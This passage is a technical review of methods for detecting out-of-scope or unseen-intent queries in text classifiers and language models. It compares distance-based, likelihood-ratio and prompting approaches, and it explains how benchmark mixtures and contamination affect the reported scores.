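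In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested whether the covariance estimate or the network was limiting detection. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 60 ROSTD examples and got an AUROC of 85.0%. When they kept the same network but computed the covariance from about 30,000 training texts, AUROC rose to 98.9%, so the main weakness was the covariance estimate, not the network's vectors. Most of the gain came from the first 400 texts.

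A developer with 60 examples has no such collection, so Talur and colleagues adjusted the matrix instead:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is 0.1. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0 in another, v is 2 and the adjusted variances are 3.8 and 0.2. The second direction now affects the score, and a deviation of 1 along it scores 1/0.2 = 5. The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, with five examples per intent.

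| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, unadjusted | 85.1 | 76.6 | 94.3 |
| Mahalanobis, adjusted | 94.4 | 90.2 | 94.8 |
| MSP | 92.1 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| Energy score | 93.9 | 88.9 | 95.0 |

The adjustment fixes the method but gives it little advantage over the energy score, which is within about 1.5 points of it on every dataset. CLINC150 gains least because its 150 intents provide 750 vectors even with five examples each.

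Talur and colleagues found that adding known intents brings unseen queries closer to the known ones. When they increased the number of known CLINC150 intents from 3 to 20, the distance from an out-of-scope query to the nearest centre shrank by 20%. With all 150, the average distance between supported and out-of-scope queries was 37% shorter. A threshold chosen for an assistant with few intents may therefore accept too many out-of-scope queries once more intents are added.

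### Nearest neighbours and several centres

A class centre represents a class poorly if its texts form separate groups. Some balance requests may ask whether the user can afford something, while others ask for a figure, and the average of the two groups may lie where there are no requests at all. A nearest-neighbour score avoids the problem by comparing a new text with individual known texts. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, include one that uses the highest cosine similarity to any known text in the validation set:

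s(x) = −max over i of cos(h, h_i)

This score requires no assumption about the shape of a class, but it treats every stored example as correctly labeled. If a question about student loans is stored among the balance examples by mistake, new questions about student loans will get a normal score.

Xu and colleagues compromise by giving each intent two centres. They use a simplified Mahalanobis distance that scales each coordinate by its variance within the cluster but does not account for how coordinates vary together. Their choice of network made a large difference. With 25% of the BANKING77 intents known, the F1 on unseen queries was 94.0% with vectors from MiniLM, a network of 22 million parameters, and 64.4% with vectors from a language model of 135 million parameters. A distance is only useful if the network places texts with similar meanings close together, and a larger network does not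 necessarily do that better.

### What contrastive training changes

Contrastive training works on the distances between texts directly, pulling together texts of the same class and pushing apart texts of different classes. Zhou and colleagues add one of two such losses to the ordinary classification loss. The standard version raises the cosine similarity of same-class pairs relative to other pairs, but it has little further effect once the difference is large enough. They therefore designed a version with a margin:

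- **Same class.** The penalty is the squared distance ‖h_i − h_p‖².
- **Different classes.** The penalty is max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²), where ξ is the largest squared distance between any two same-class texts in the batch.

If the two balance requests farthest apart have a squared distance of 9, then a balance request and a transfer request with a squared distance of 4 add a penalty of 5. Such a pair with a squared distance of 12 adds none. Training therefore moves requests of the same class closer together and requests of other classes farther away.

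Zhou and colleagues expect that features which separate the known classes will also separate unseen ones. This fails when the feature that distinguishes an unseen class did not vary among the known classes. For example, if an assistant supports questions about a bill's amount but not its due date, training groups the bill questions together, and questions about due dates may end up in the same group.

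Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect detection with the margin version and Mahalanobis distance. But the gain over ordinary fine-tuning can be small when the unseen texts come from unrelated datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 on newsgroup posts and reproduced figures from *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* for the same task. In those figures, ordinary fine-tuning had an AUROC of 98.1% with SST-2 as the OOD set, and Zhou and colleagues' method had 97.8%. The AUROCs were 94.5% and 95.6% with RTE, and 96.1% and 96.9% with IMDB.

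Results on held-out intents vary much more. In *DROID*'s comparison, a contrastive nearest-neighbour method scored an F1 of 93.6% on unseen CLINC150 queries, slightly above ADB. On StackOverflow it scored 15.3%, while ADB scored 91.0%.

### Two encoders in DROID

*DROID* (2025), an extended version of DETER, combines vectors from two networks on the assumption that each captures something the other misses. The networks are the general-purpose Universal Sentence Encoder and TSDAE, which is trained on unlabelled text to give a sentence with deleted words a similar vector to the original. DROID keeps both networks fixed, reduces each vector to 256 numbers, joins the two and passes them to a small classifier with an extra class for unsupported queries. Only about 1.6 million parameters need training.

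Like DETER, DROID is trained on mixed vectors and borrowed sentences, typically 500 of each per pass through the data, and uses a threshold of 0.7. It doesn't measure distance at test time. Training on mixed vectors again relies on the assumption that unseen classes lie between known ones.

DROID's F1 on unseen queries falls as the share of known intents rises. On BANKING77, it is 96.6% with 25% of intents known, 94.4% with 50% and 91.2% with 75%. The corresponding scores on StackOverflow are 97.2%, 94.0% and 90.1%. The choice of text for training TSDAE strongly affects the results. On BANKING77 with 25% of intents known, a TSDAE trained on CLINC150 text gave an F1 of 95.6% on unseen queries and 90.8% on known intents, compared with 89.8% and 65.6% for a version without that training.

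These results are hard to compare with those of other methods. As with DETER, every test set includes the 1,200 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150, which a TSDAE trained on CLINC150 text may recognise by their source. Xu and colleagues list many of the same scores for competing methods but don't mention adding these queries, so DROID and its competitors may have been tested on different data. The DROID paper says the threshold was tuned only on known intents, but its validation data also contained 221 unrelated texts labelled as unknown.

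### Perplexity and why it can mislead

A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the text. Since every extra word lowers the product, researchers often use perplexity, which averages over the T words:

perplexity = exp(−(log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})) / T)

Three words with a probability of 0.1 each have a likelihood of 0.001 and a perplexity of 10. Ten words with a probability of 0.5 each have a likelihood just under 0.001 but a perplexity of 2.

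Averaging corrects for length but not for common wording. "Is it raining?" consists mostly of words that are common in any English text, while "Cancel stolen card" contains rarer ones. A model trained on the bank's requests can therefore assign a higher probability to the weather question, even though the bank doesn't support it. Using perplexity to detect unseen classes assumes that their texts are harder to predict than those of known classes. This is true more often for a change in style or source than for a new class.

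### Dividing by a background model

The likelihood ratio divides a text's probability under a model M, trained on the known texts, by its probability under a background model B, which should capture only general patterns. The division is meant to cancel the effect of those patterns, which can make any text easy to predict. The example below uses invented probabilities for "Is it raining?"

| Word | Model M | Background model B | M / B |
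|---|---|---|---|
| Is | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| it | 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| raining | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Whole text | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 1 |

Suppose "Cancel stolen card" has a probability of 0.0000004 under M, one fifth that of the weather question. Its words are much rarer under B, so the ratios of their probabilities under M to those under B are 4, 5 and 20, which multiply to 400. The weather question looks more normal under M alone, but the supported request has a much higher ratio.

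Ren and colleagues had used this ratio for DNA. Gangal and colleagues adapted it to requests by training B on the same texts as M after replacing each word, with a probability of one half, by a random one. They drew the replacements in three ways:

- **Uniform.** Every word in the vocabulary is equally likely.
- **Unigram.** A word's chance is proportional to its frequency.
- **Uniroot.** A word's chance is proportional to the square root of its frequency.

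If "my" occurs 100 times as often as "overdraft", the two words are equally likely to be drawn under the uniform scheme, but "my" is 100 times as likely to be drawn under unigram and 10 times as likely under uniroot.

The ratio relies on B learning general patterns but not the subject matter. Podolskiy and colleagues object that a background model can still learn meaning from damaged texts, and they found its training unstable. The ratio also relies on unseen requests containing words or phrases unusual for the known classes. "When is my card payment due?" may have a high ratio even if a bank's system has no class for it, because every word is typical of banking.

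### A generative classifier

A language model trained on all requests together ignores which intent each one belongs to. Gangal and colleagues therefore also trained a generative classifier, which predicts the next word from the preceding words and an intent label. This gives p(x | y), the probability of text x if its intent is y. Weighting by p(y), each intent's share of the training data, and adding up gives the probability of the text:

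p(x) = Σ_y p(x | y) p(y)

Suppose the intents balance, transfer and lost card make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training data. An unsupported question has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under each of the first two intents and 10⁻⁷ under lost card. Multiplying each probability by the intent's share of the data gives 0.8 × 10⁻⁹, 0.15 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁹, which add up to about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Lost card supplies 84% of this total, so a classifier that reported only that percentage would look confident. The total for a real lost card report might be 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 80 times larger. The method can use this difference, which softmax discards.

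The generative classifier can also replace M in the likelihood ratio. The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, for each combination when 75% of the SNIPS intents are known.

| Background model | ROSTD, language model | ROSTD, generative classifier | SNIPS, language model | SNIPS, generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 97.4 | 81.7 | 85.2 |
| Uniform | 94.7 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
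| Unigram | 93.6 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Uniroot | 96.4 | 98.2 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

Intent labels help in every row. The ratio adds between 7 and 12 points on SNIPS, where unigram noise works best. On ROSTD it adds at most one point, and uniform and unigram noise lower the language model's AUROC. Every ratio also gives the language model a worse FPR95 on ROSTD, which rises from 18.9% without a background model to 42.2% with unigram noise. This contradicts the claim by Gangal and colleagues that ratios always outperform likelihood alone. The ratio may do worse here because ROSTD's unseen sentences also differ in style, and the ratio partly removes that clue.

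Detection with the sum relies on a text of an unseen class being improbable under every known intent. However, a request to read a text message may still be fairly probable under the intent for sending one. The sum also does not remove the effects of length and common words, which is why the ratio helps so much on SNIPS.

### Comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues replaced the damaged-text model with a pretrained large language model, which has already learned general English. They fine-tune a copy on the known texts and compute:

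S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning makes texts like the training data more probable, so S is lower for them than for other texts. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model already has both versions needed for the ratio. On the newsgroup posts and SST-2 reviews, Llama 2's raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.8% because the reviews are much shorter. The ratio's AUROC was 100%.

The table gives the AUROC for intents as a percentage, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last column shows Podolskiy and colleagues' method, which uses the intent labels. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same splits.

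| Dataset | Likelihood | Ratio | Mahalanobis with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | 91.2 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| CLINC150 | 82.1 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

The ratio improves on likelihood every time, but on CLINC150 it remains 6.5 points behind the much smaller RoBERTa. Using the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more when there are 150 intents. Without labels, a model fine-tuned on requests from ten domains may learn only what requests to an assistant look like, and the out-of-scope queries look like such requests too. The SNIPS result comes from a single split with weather and restaurant bookings held out, which avoids the confusion between screenings and creative works that affected the Mahalanobis detector.

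This ratio assumes that unseen texts are ordinary language from outside the training domain. Spam text messages break the assumption because senders misspell words to get past filters. Misspellings are improbable under both models, so the ratio cancels out the evidence that makes the message suspicious. On a collection of text messages, with no spam in training, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 96.0% and the ratio 86.6%. On the Enron emails, the ratio did better, with 99.1% compared with 72.1% for likelihood.

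Short texts cause a different problem, because a few words may not reveal whether a question belongs to the model's domain. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that another team had fine-tuned for mathematics, using general-knowledge questions as OOD data. The ratio computed on the questions alone had an AUROC of 21%, so it usually ranked the two kinds of question in the wrong order. When they computed the ratio on the model's answers instead, AUROC rose to 64%. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the model calculated a percentage of states and answered "30".

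## What counts as unseen for a pretrained language model

"Unseen" can mean that a class is absent from the label list, from the labelled training data, or from everything the model processed in training, including pretraining. For example, a bank can leave student loans off its assistant's list of intents and collect no example questions about them, but the pretraining text of RoBERTa or Llama 2 almost certainly mentions student loans many times. The table shows how a class can be unseen in one sense but not another.

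| Request to the bank's assistant | On the label list | Labelled examples | In the pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lost card, after the bank drops this intent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Card freeze, just added to a prompt by name | Yes | No | Yes |
| Student loans | No | No | Yes |
| A savings product launched after pretraining ended | No | No | No |

Holding out a class removes its name from the list of classes and its texts from the labelled data, but doesn't change the pretraining text. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* states in a footnote the usual convention that in-distribution (ID) refers to the dataset for the task, not to the pretraining data. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing large language models, argues that the conventional idea of distribution shift fits these models less well because their tasks have no clear boundaries.

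The convention is realistic for most purposes. When a customer asks a bank's assistant about student loans, the assistant's language model has usually been trained on plenty of text about them, but it still has to detect that the bank's list of classes doesn't cover them.

### When the benchmark is in the pretraining text

Contamination, which occurs when the pretraining text includes the benchmark, is more troublesome. Xu and colleagues give public GitHub addresses for CLINC150, StackOverflow and BANKING77, so anyone who collects web text may pick up the queries along with their labels. A model that had memorised CLINC150 could reject "create a contact labeled mom" because the file marks it as out of scope. Memorisation could also help with held-out intents, though less directly. A model might associate a question about contactless payments with the label contactless_not_working and reject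 the question because that label is missing from its prompt. In both cases, the score would overstate how well the model handles new customer requests.

Release dates can sometimes show whether a model's pretraining text included a dataset. RoBERTa appeared in July 2019, shortly before CLINC150, so its pretraining text almost certainly did not include those queries. It could have included newsgroup posts and film reviews that had been online for years. Recent language models could have been trained on all of these datasets. Rodrigues and Vas report no contamination check for Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is unclear whether memorization contributed to the model's 85.6% recall on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries.

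*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* replaces intent names with codes, such as "Label-" followed by a random number, so that models cannot exploit patterns in the names, especially on public datasets. This makes a memorised label less useful, although a model could still recognise the query. Private data provide better protection, but nobody else can repeat the test.

### Encoders with and without fine-tuning

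A developer can use the vectors of a pretrained encoder such as RoBERTa without fine-tuning it. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* compares this frozen encoder with fine-tuned versions. The table gives the AUROC of each, as a percentage, using Mahalanobis distance.

| ID texts | OOD texts | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | MNLI sentence pairs | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Newsgroup posts | Image captions | 100.0 | 96.2 |
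| Newsgroup posts | HuffPost news | 100.0 | 95.7 |
| Newsgroup posts | CLINC150 queries | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | 99.6 | 89.3 |
| HuffPost news, some classes | HuffPost news, other classes | 55.0 | 87.7 |

The frozen encoder scored at least 99.0% on all eight pairs that combine two datasets, including three not shown, but it did little better than guessing on held-out news classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution articles, it also accepted 94% of the articles from unseen classes, compared with 47% after fine-tuning.

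The paper calls the newsgroup pairs semantic shifts, but they also involve a large background shift. The news split, which it calls a same-domain shift, is much closer to a test of new classes alone. The near-perfect detection in the paper's title therefore comes mostly from recognizing a text's source.

Frozen RoBERTa maps the texts in each dataset to a single tight cluster of vectors. The centres of the news classes are only 3 degrees apart on average, and articles from an unseen class land in the same cluster as the rest. One pass of fine-tuning moves the known class centres about 89 degrees apart, and texts from unseen classes then tend to fall outside the known groups. The choice of distance also affects detection. A nearest-neighbour score raised the frozen encoder's AUROC on the news split to 81.6%, but fine-tuning still did better, at 92.5%.

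The news results for ordinary and contrastive fine-tuning are identical on all eight measurements, which suggests a copying error. The conclusion still holds, because another version, with extra pretraining on the ID texts before fine-tuning, scored 87.6%.

Chen and colleagues found the same reversal across their eight pairs. The table shows the percentage of out-of-distribution (OOD) texts each detector accepts when set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) texts, so lower is better. GNOME is their combination of the two encoders.

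| ID texts | Main kind of shift | Frozen | Fine-tuned | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 reviews | Background | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Tweets | Background | 44.4 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| HuffPost news | Semantic | 90.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| CLINC150 | Semantic | 73.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Average of four pairs | Background | 29.9 | 81.0 | 36.9 |
| Average of four pairs | Semantic | 70.7 | 33.9 | 36.1 |

Some of the frozen encoder's weakness on new classes comes from how researchers extract its vector. These results use the vector at the marker in front of the text. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of all tokens in the first and last layers, the encoder accepted 47.5% of semantically shifted texts, down from 70.7%. A larger network did not help, as frozen RoBERTa-large accepted 83.6% of these texts, more than the base version.

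### How GNOME combines the two

GNOME measures a text's Mahalanobis distance d from the known classes in both encoders. It puts the distances on a common scale and averages them:

s(x) = ½ · [(d_frozen(x) − μ_frozen) / σ_frozen + (d_tuned(x) − μ_tuned) / σ_tuned]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances among ID validation texts, and a high score indicates an OOD text. Suppose these distances average 700 in the frozen encoder, with a standard deviation of 50, and 40 in the fine-tuned one, with a standard deviation of 20. A question about student loans in ordinary customer language has distances of 720 and 120, which are 0.4 and 4 standard deviations above average, so its score is 2.2. A balance request in the style of a solicitor's letter has distances of 900 and 44, which are 4 and 0.2 standard deviations above average, so its score is 2.1. Adding the raw distances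 would have given the frozen encoder far more influence because its distances are larger.

GNOME had the lowest average error over all eight pairs. It accepted 36.5% of OOD texts, compared with 50.3% for the frozen encoder and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. But it gives the solicitor's request almost the same score as the student loan question. A bank that wants to reject new intents and still answer oddly worded requests would do slightly better with the fine-tuned encoder alone, which accepted 33.9% of the semantically shifted texts.

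Large language models can also serve as encoders. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports that, without fine-tuning, models of every size detected far OOD texts almost perfectly, but only the 65-billion-parameter model detected near OOD texts satisfactorily. Fine-tuning greatly improved near OOD detection. Cosine distance worked well as a score, which the paper attributes to the models' vectors pointing in many directions, whereas BERT-family vectors lie in a narrow cone. As with smaller encoders, pretraining is often enough to separate sources, but separating similar classes usually takes labelled examples.

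### Asking a model to pick a label or decline

A developer can also ask a language model instead of measuring distances. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave the model a list of the supported intents and asked it to answer with one of them or "unknown".

They compared the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT with UniNL, a fine-tuned encoder with a nearest-neighbour score, on held-out intents. On BANKING77, ChatGPT rejected 39%, 22% and 16% of unseen queries when 25%, 50% and 75% of intents were known, while UniNL rejected 93%, 78% and 86%. ChatGPT did better on CLINC150, rejecting 58%, 37% and 33%, probably because that dataset's intents are less alike, but UniNL rejected at least 77% at every ratio. UniNL had labelled examples and ChatGPT had only the names of the intents, so the results show which system worked better but not which made better use of the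 same information.

Wang and colleagues kept the number of unseen intents at 20 and varied the number of known ones to isolate the effect of list length. The results in the table are percentages.

| Known intents | Unseen queries rejected, no examples | Unseen queries rejected, five examples per intent | Known-intent accuracy, no examples | Known-intent accuracy, five examples per intent | Unseen queries rejected by UniNL |
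|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 79.5 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 65.8 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 87.9 |
| 30 | 30.6 | 47.6 | 74.3 | 92.0 | 78.1 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 32.8 | 67.3 | 86.8 | 77.3 |

When the number of known intents rose from 5 to 40, ChatGPT's recall fell by 41 points without examples and 56 points with them, while UniNL's fell by only 14. Every extra label is another possible match for an unsupported query. Examples helped a lot when the list was short. With 40 intents, five examples per intent raised accuracy on known intents by almost 20 points but barely changed the rejection rate, whereas one example per intent raised that rate to 45.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that too many examples act as noise. Alternatively, more examples may give the model more superficial resemblances on which to match queries.

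At the time, a stronger model was little better at rejecting queries with unseen intents. With 20 known intents, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 87.5% on known intents, compared with 74.8% for ChatGPT, but it rejected 49.5% of unseen queries, only one point more than ChatGPT.

The wording of the prompt also affected how often Llama 2 rejected unseen queries. It rejected 49.5% with the original prompt, 42.0% when asked to give a reason before its answer, and 28.4% when asked to name the new intent. Even describing the model's role as detecting out-of-domain queries lowered the rate, to 40.8%.

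Many of the errors involved similar labels. ChatGPT assigned "Can you tell me if my topup has been cancelled?" to an intent about charges for topping up by bank transfer, although the correct answer was "unknown". With all 150 CLINC150 intents in the prompt, about 8.5% of its answers were neither a listed intent nor "unknown", such as "math" for a question about prime numbers. Wang and colleagues count these answers as failures to follow instructions, but a developer could treat any unlisted label as a rejection, which would have been correct for the prime number question.

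### How broad the labels are

*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* tests seven models of the Claude and Mistral families on six sets of queries from real shopping and customer-service systems. The models received a description of each intent and the labelled examples most similar to the query, and were instructed to reason step by step. Mistral Large had the highest average recall on out-of-scope queries, 64.1%, followed by Claude 3 Haiku with 60.1%. SetFit, a small sentence encoder fine-tuned on the known intents and on damaged copies of their queries, reached 48.9%.

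Rejection rates vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Haiku rejected 96% of out-of-scope queries in a dataset with eight intents, but only 2 of 56 in a set of shopping-forum questions with 13 intents. The number of intents probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

The researchers tested the effect of label breadth in a controlled experiment. They wrote queries for 20 narrow intents, half of them requests to recommend a product and half requests to evaluate one, then merged up to five intents of the same kind to make broader ones. For instance, a broad label might cover recommendations by budget, warranty and delivery date, while recommendations by customer rating stay out of scope. They gave each model one to five labels. Detection of out-of-scope queries got worse as the labels became broader or more numerous, and the decline was much steeper for the language models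 than for SetFit. Breadth hardly affected the language models' accuracy on supported queries, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would miss the problem.

The paper recommends narrow labels and short lists. These goals conflict for a service of fixed size, because splitting a broad intent into narrow ones makes the list longer.

### Getting a score out of an answer

A written answer either names a known intent or rejects the query, so the researchers in the controlled test scored each answer 0 or 1. With only these two scores, AUROC is the average of the share of out-of-scope queries rejected and the share of supported queries accepted. A model that rejects 70% of out-of-scope queries and accepts 90% of supported ones gets 80%. This is a valid AUROC, but it describes only one operating point, so a developer can't use it to choose a stricter or more lenient threshold.

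Token probabilities would allow a finer score. For example, a system could reject every query for which the model gives "unknown" a probability above 25%. It would then reject a query with "balance" at 60% and "unknown" at 30%. The developer needs access to those probabilities and has to correct for the length of each label name. None of the prompted tests described here evaluates such a threshold.

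Classifying a query repeatedly gives another measure of uncertainty. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, SetFit classifies each query up to 20 times, with a random 10% of its internal values switched off each time (Monte Carlo dropout). If the runs disagree, within a set limit, the query goes to a large model. With ten runs and Claude 3 Haiku as the large model, average F1 was 73.7% on the five datasets other than the forum questions. Haiku alone scored 76.0% but took more than twice as long per query. However, the runs can agree on a query that is out of scope. For example, a classifier that confuses due dates with amounts owed may label a question about a due date bill_balance all ten times.

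The paper's last method uses the language model's internal vectors. Mistral 7B first assigns the query to a known intent, with no option to decline. The system then compares the query's vector with those of that intent's training examples and rejects the query if the average similarity is too low. The table compares this method with an ordinary prompt on three public datasets from working chatbots. All values are percentages.

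| Dataset | Out-of-scope recall, prompt | Out-of-scope recall, two steps | In-scope accuracy, prompt | In-scope accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 46.5 | 71.5 | 84.2 | 76.7 |
| Curekart | 37.6 | 78.2 | 86.3 | 73.6 |
| PowerPlay11 | 20.5 | 95.0 | 68.9 | 41.1 |

The method checks a single intent against actual examples instead of comparing "none" with dozens of labels at once. But many of the extra queries it rejects are supported. On PowerPlay11, the two-step system handled only 41% of supported queries correctly.

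### Sending only the doubtful queries to a large model

Because large models are slow, much of the work from 2025 runs a small classifier first. In Zaera and colleagues' system, DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, ranks the intents by likelihood. If its vector for the query is hard to reconstruct from those of the training queries, the system sends the query to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The prompt describes the top three intents and offers "out of scope" as a fourth answer.

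Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama using only queries from known intents. Each query appears twice, once with the classifier's top three intents and once with three wrong intents, where the right answer is "out of scope". For example, "Send £50 to Ana" is a transfer when transfer is among the options, but out of scope when the options are balance, lost card and card freeze. The model thus learns to judge whether a query is in scope by the intents listed, even if the query's true intent has plenty of labelled examples. But the wrong intents are chosen at random, so most are probably easy to rule out, unlike bill_balance for a question about a due date.

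They tested the system on 6,492 requests, covering 42 intents, from users of their company's deployed assistant. When every request went to Llama, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and in-scope accuracy from 76.8% to 85.6%. Precision on out-of-scope queries stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the rejections were wrong. Without fine-tuning, the system's F1 fell as more requests went to Llama, from 83.1% with the least routing to 74.8% when Llama handled everything.

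Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, tried a similar arrangement on conversations between three or more participants. They trained BERT five times on ten examples per intent and measured how much the five versions' probabilities differed. If the difference was large, they gave a language model the utterance, the three before it, and a shortlist of intents that together had at least 85% of BERT's probability.

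One of their datasets contains conversations with a hospital receptionist robot and has eight intents. The published percentages imply a test set of 160 utterances, 27 of them out of scope, and the counts below.

| System | Out-of-scope utterances rejected (of 27) | Supported utterances rejected (of 133) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 23 | 63 |
| Llama 3 70B, full list | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B after BERT, shortened list | 2 | 4 |
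| Mixtral 8×7B, full list | 3 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8×7B after BERT, shortened list | 15 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, full list | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B after BERT, shortened list | 9 | 4 |

Shortening the list led to more rejections in every case, but DeepSeek gained only two utterances, and Mixtral made 28 more false alarms along with its 12 extra detections. The full list has only eight intents, yet all three language models missed most of the unsupported utterances, so a short list does not guarantee good detection. On dialogue from television programmes, with 30 intents, DeepSeek's F1 on out-of-scope utterances was 35.1% alone and 29.5% in the combined system. People scored 62.8% on the same task, which suggests that the labels leave much room for disagreement.

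### Tests from 2026

These models are all out of date, and the little evidence on newer ones is more encouraging. Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved its high recall with all 150 CLINC150 intents in the prompt, without the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw with 40. However, the unseen queries were different, and contamination could have helped.

Rodrigues and Vas also split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps, with 75 each. RoBERTa, trained on app A, scored 96.8% on A's queries and 0% on B's, because it has no outputs for B's intents. Claude received the list of intents for the app being tested and, with no training, scored 94.3% on A's queries and 93.9% on B's. For Claude, a new label list is enough to make an unseen class a known one. Rodrigues and Vas did not run the most informative test, which would give Claude app B's queries with app A's list and count how many it rejects.

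In Löwe and Silcock's clustering system, GPT-5-mini assigns each text to a group or to "none" using names and descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.7, but no examples. They report only overall scores for the grouping, not recall on the out-of-scope queries. No published test appears to hold out some intents and give the rest to one of the strongest models of 2026. The low scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore describe older models and are not an estimate of what current models can do.

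### Can a model infer the scope from the labels?

On one view, label descriptions turn detection into reading comprehension. The model has to determine whether a request matches the description of what the service covers, so better reading comprehension should improve detection. The app experiment supports this view, as does Claude's result on CLINC150, where most intents have self-explanatory names.

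The opposing view is that the people who run a service decide its scope, and a class name records very little of that decision. Neither a person nor a better model can tell from the name "card_not_working" whether the bank wants contactless faults handled there. The experiment on label breadth fits this view, since the models still sorted supported queries well but became worse at identifying where the broader intents ended. The two-step method's higher recall also fits, because the training examples contain evidence about scope that the names lack.

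Fuller descriptions narrow the gap between the two views without closing it. Zaera and colleagues gave Llama their company's annotation guidelines for each candidate intent, and without fine-tuning it still accepted about 60% of the out-of-scope requests. That model was small, and a stronger one might have used the guidelines better. But *MisleadQA* (October 2026), a study of question answering, found a similar weakness. It gave models passages that explicitly stated what they applied to and tested whether the models could tell if each passage applied to a given question. The models were right in at least 96% of cases when the passage applied, but in only 62% when it did not. A bank that writes down exactly what its assistant covers still has to test whether the model uses that information.

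## How thresholds and test mixtures shape the reported numbers

The result of a detection test depends on the test set as well as the detector. Two researchers can run the same detector at the same threshold and report precisions of 90% and 16%, only because one used a larger share of unseen queries.

### The share of unseen texts

The precision of a detector that rejects 95% of unseen texts and wrongly rejects 10% of known ones depends on how many of the test texts are unseen. With 500 texts of each kind, it rejects 475 unseen and 50 known texts, so its precision is 475/525, or 90%. If only 20 of the 1,000 texts are unseen, it rejects 19 of them and 98 of the 980 known texts, and its precision drops to 19/117, or 16%. To get back to 90%, it could wrongly reject only about two of the 980 known texts.

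The odds that a rejected text really is unseen have two factors:

precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / false positive rate) × (unseen texts / known texts)

The first factor, here 9.5, depends on the detector and its threshold, and the second depends on the mixture chosen by whoever assembled the test. Recall and the false positive rate are therefore enough to calculate precision for a different mixture. The table shows this for the same imaginary detector, with scores as percentages.

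| Test set | Known texts | Unseen texts | Precision | F1 on unseen texts | F1 from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, 25% of intents known | 760 | 2,320 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 85.9 |
| BANKING77, 75% known | 2,320 | 760 | 75.7 | 84.2 | 39.6 |
| BANKING77, 75% known, plus 1,200 CLINC150 queries | 2,320 | 1,960 | 88.9 | 91.9 | 62.8 |
| CLINC150, all 150 intents known | 4,500 | 1,000 | 67.9 | 79.2 | 30.8 |
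| A service where 2% of requests are unseen | 980 | 20 | 16.2 | 27.7 | 3.9 |

Between the first two rows, F1 falls by almost 12 points although the detector's error rates are identical. In the paper that introduced ADB, Zhang and colleagues report a fall of 18 points between the same two settings, from 84.6% to 66.5%. Much of that fall may come from the test mixture, so the full 18 points can't be taken as evidence that unseen intents become harder to recognise when a system is trained on more intents.

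The third row uses *DROID*'s test set, which adds CLINC150's out-of-scope queries to the held-out banking intents. The extra queries raise F1 by nearly 8 points even if they are no easier to detect than the others. DROID leads the next best method in this setting by 22 points, but if its competitors were scored without the extra queries, part of that lead comes from the change in test set rather than from better detection.

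Some researchers fix the share themselves. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, a 2023 comparison of detectors on eight intent datasets, holds out intents covering about 25% of the training examples when a dataset has no unsupported queries of its own. This makes the datasets more alike, but the researchers could have chosen a different share. AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how many texts of each kind the test contains, so they avoid this problem.

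### Recomputing a published comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested RoBERTa on near and far banking queries. Both tests had 500 supported queries, but the far test had 1,000 unseen queries and the near test had 350. With five examples per intent, RoBERTa's rejections had a precision of 92.9% on the far test and 78.6% on the near test. This gap is partly due to the far test's higher proportion of unseen queries, which raises precision even if the model is no better at detecting them.

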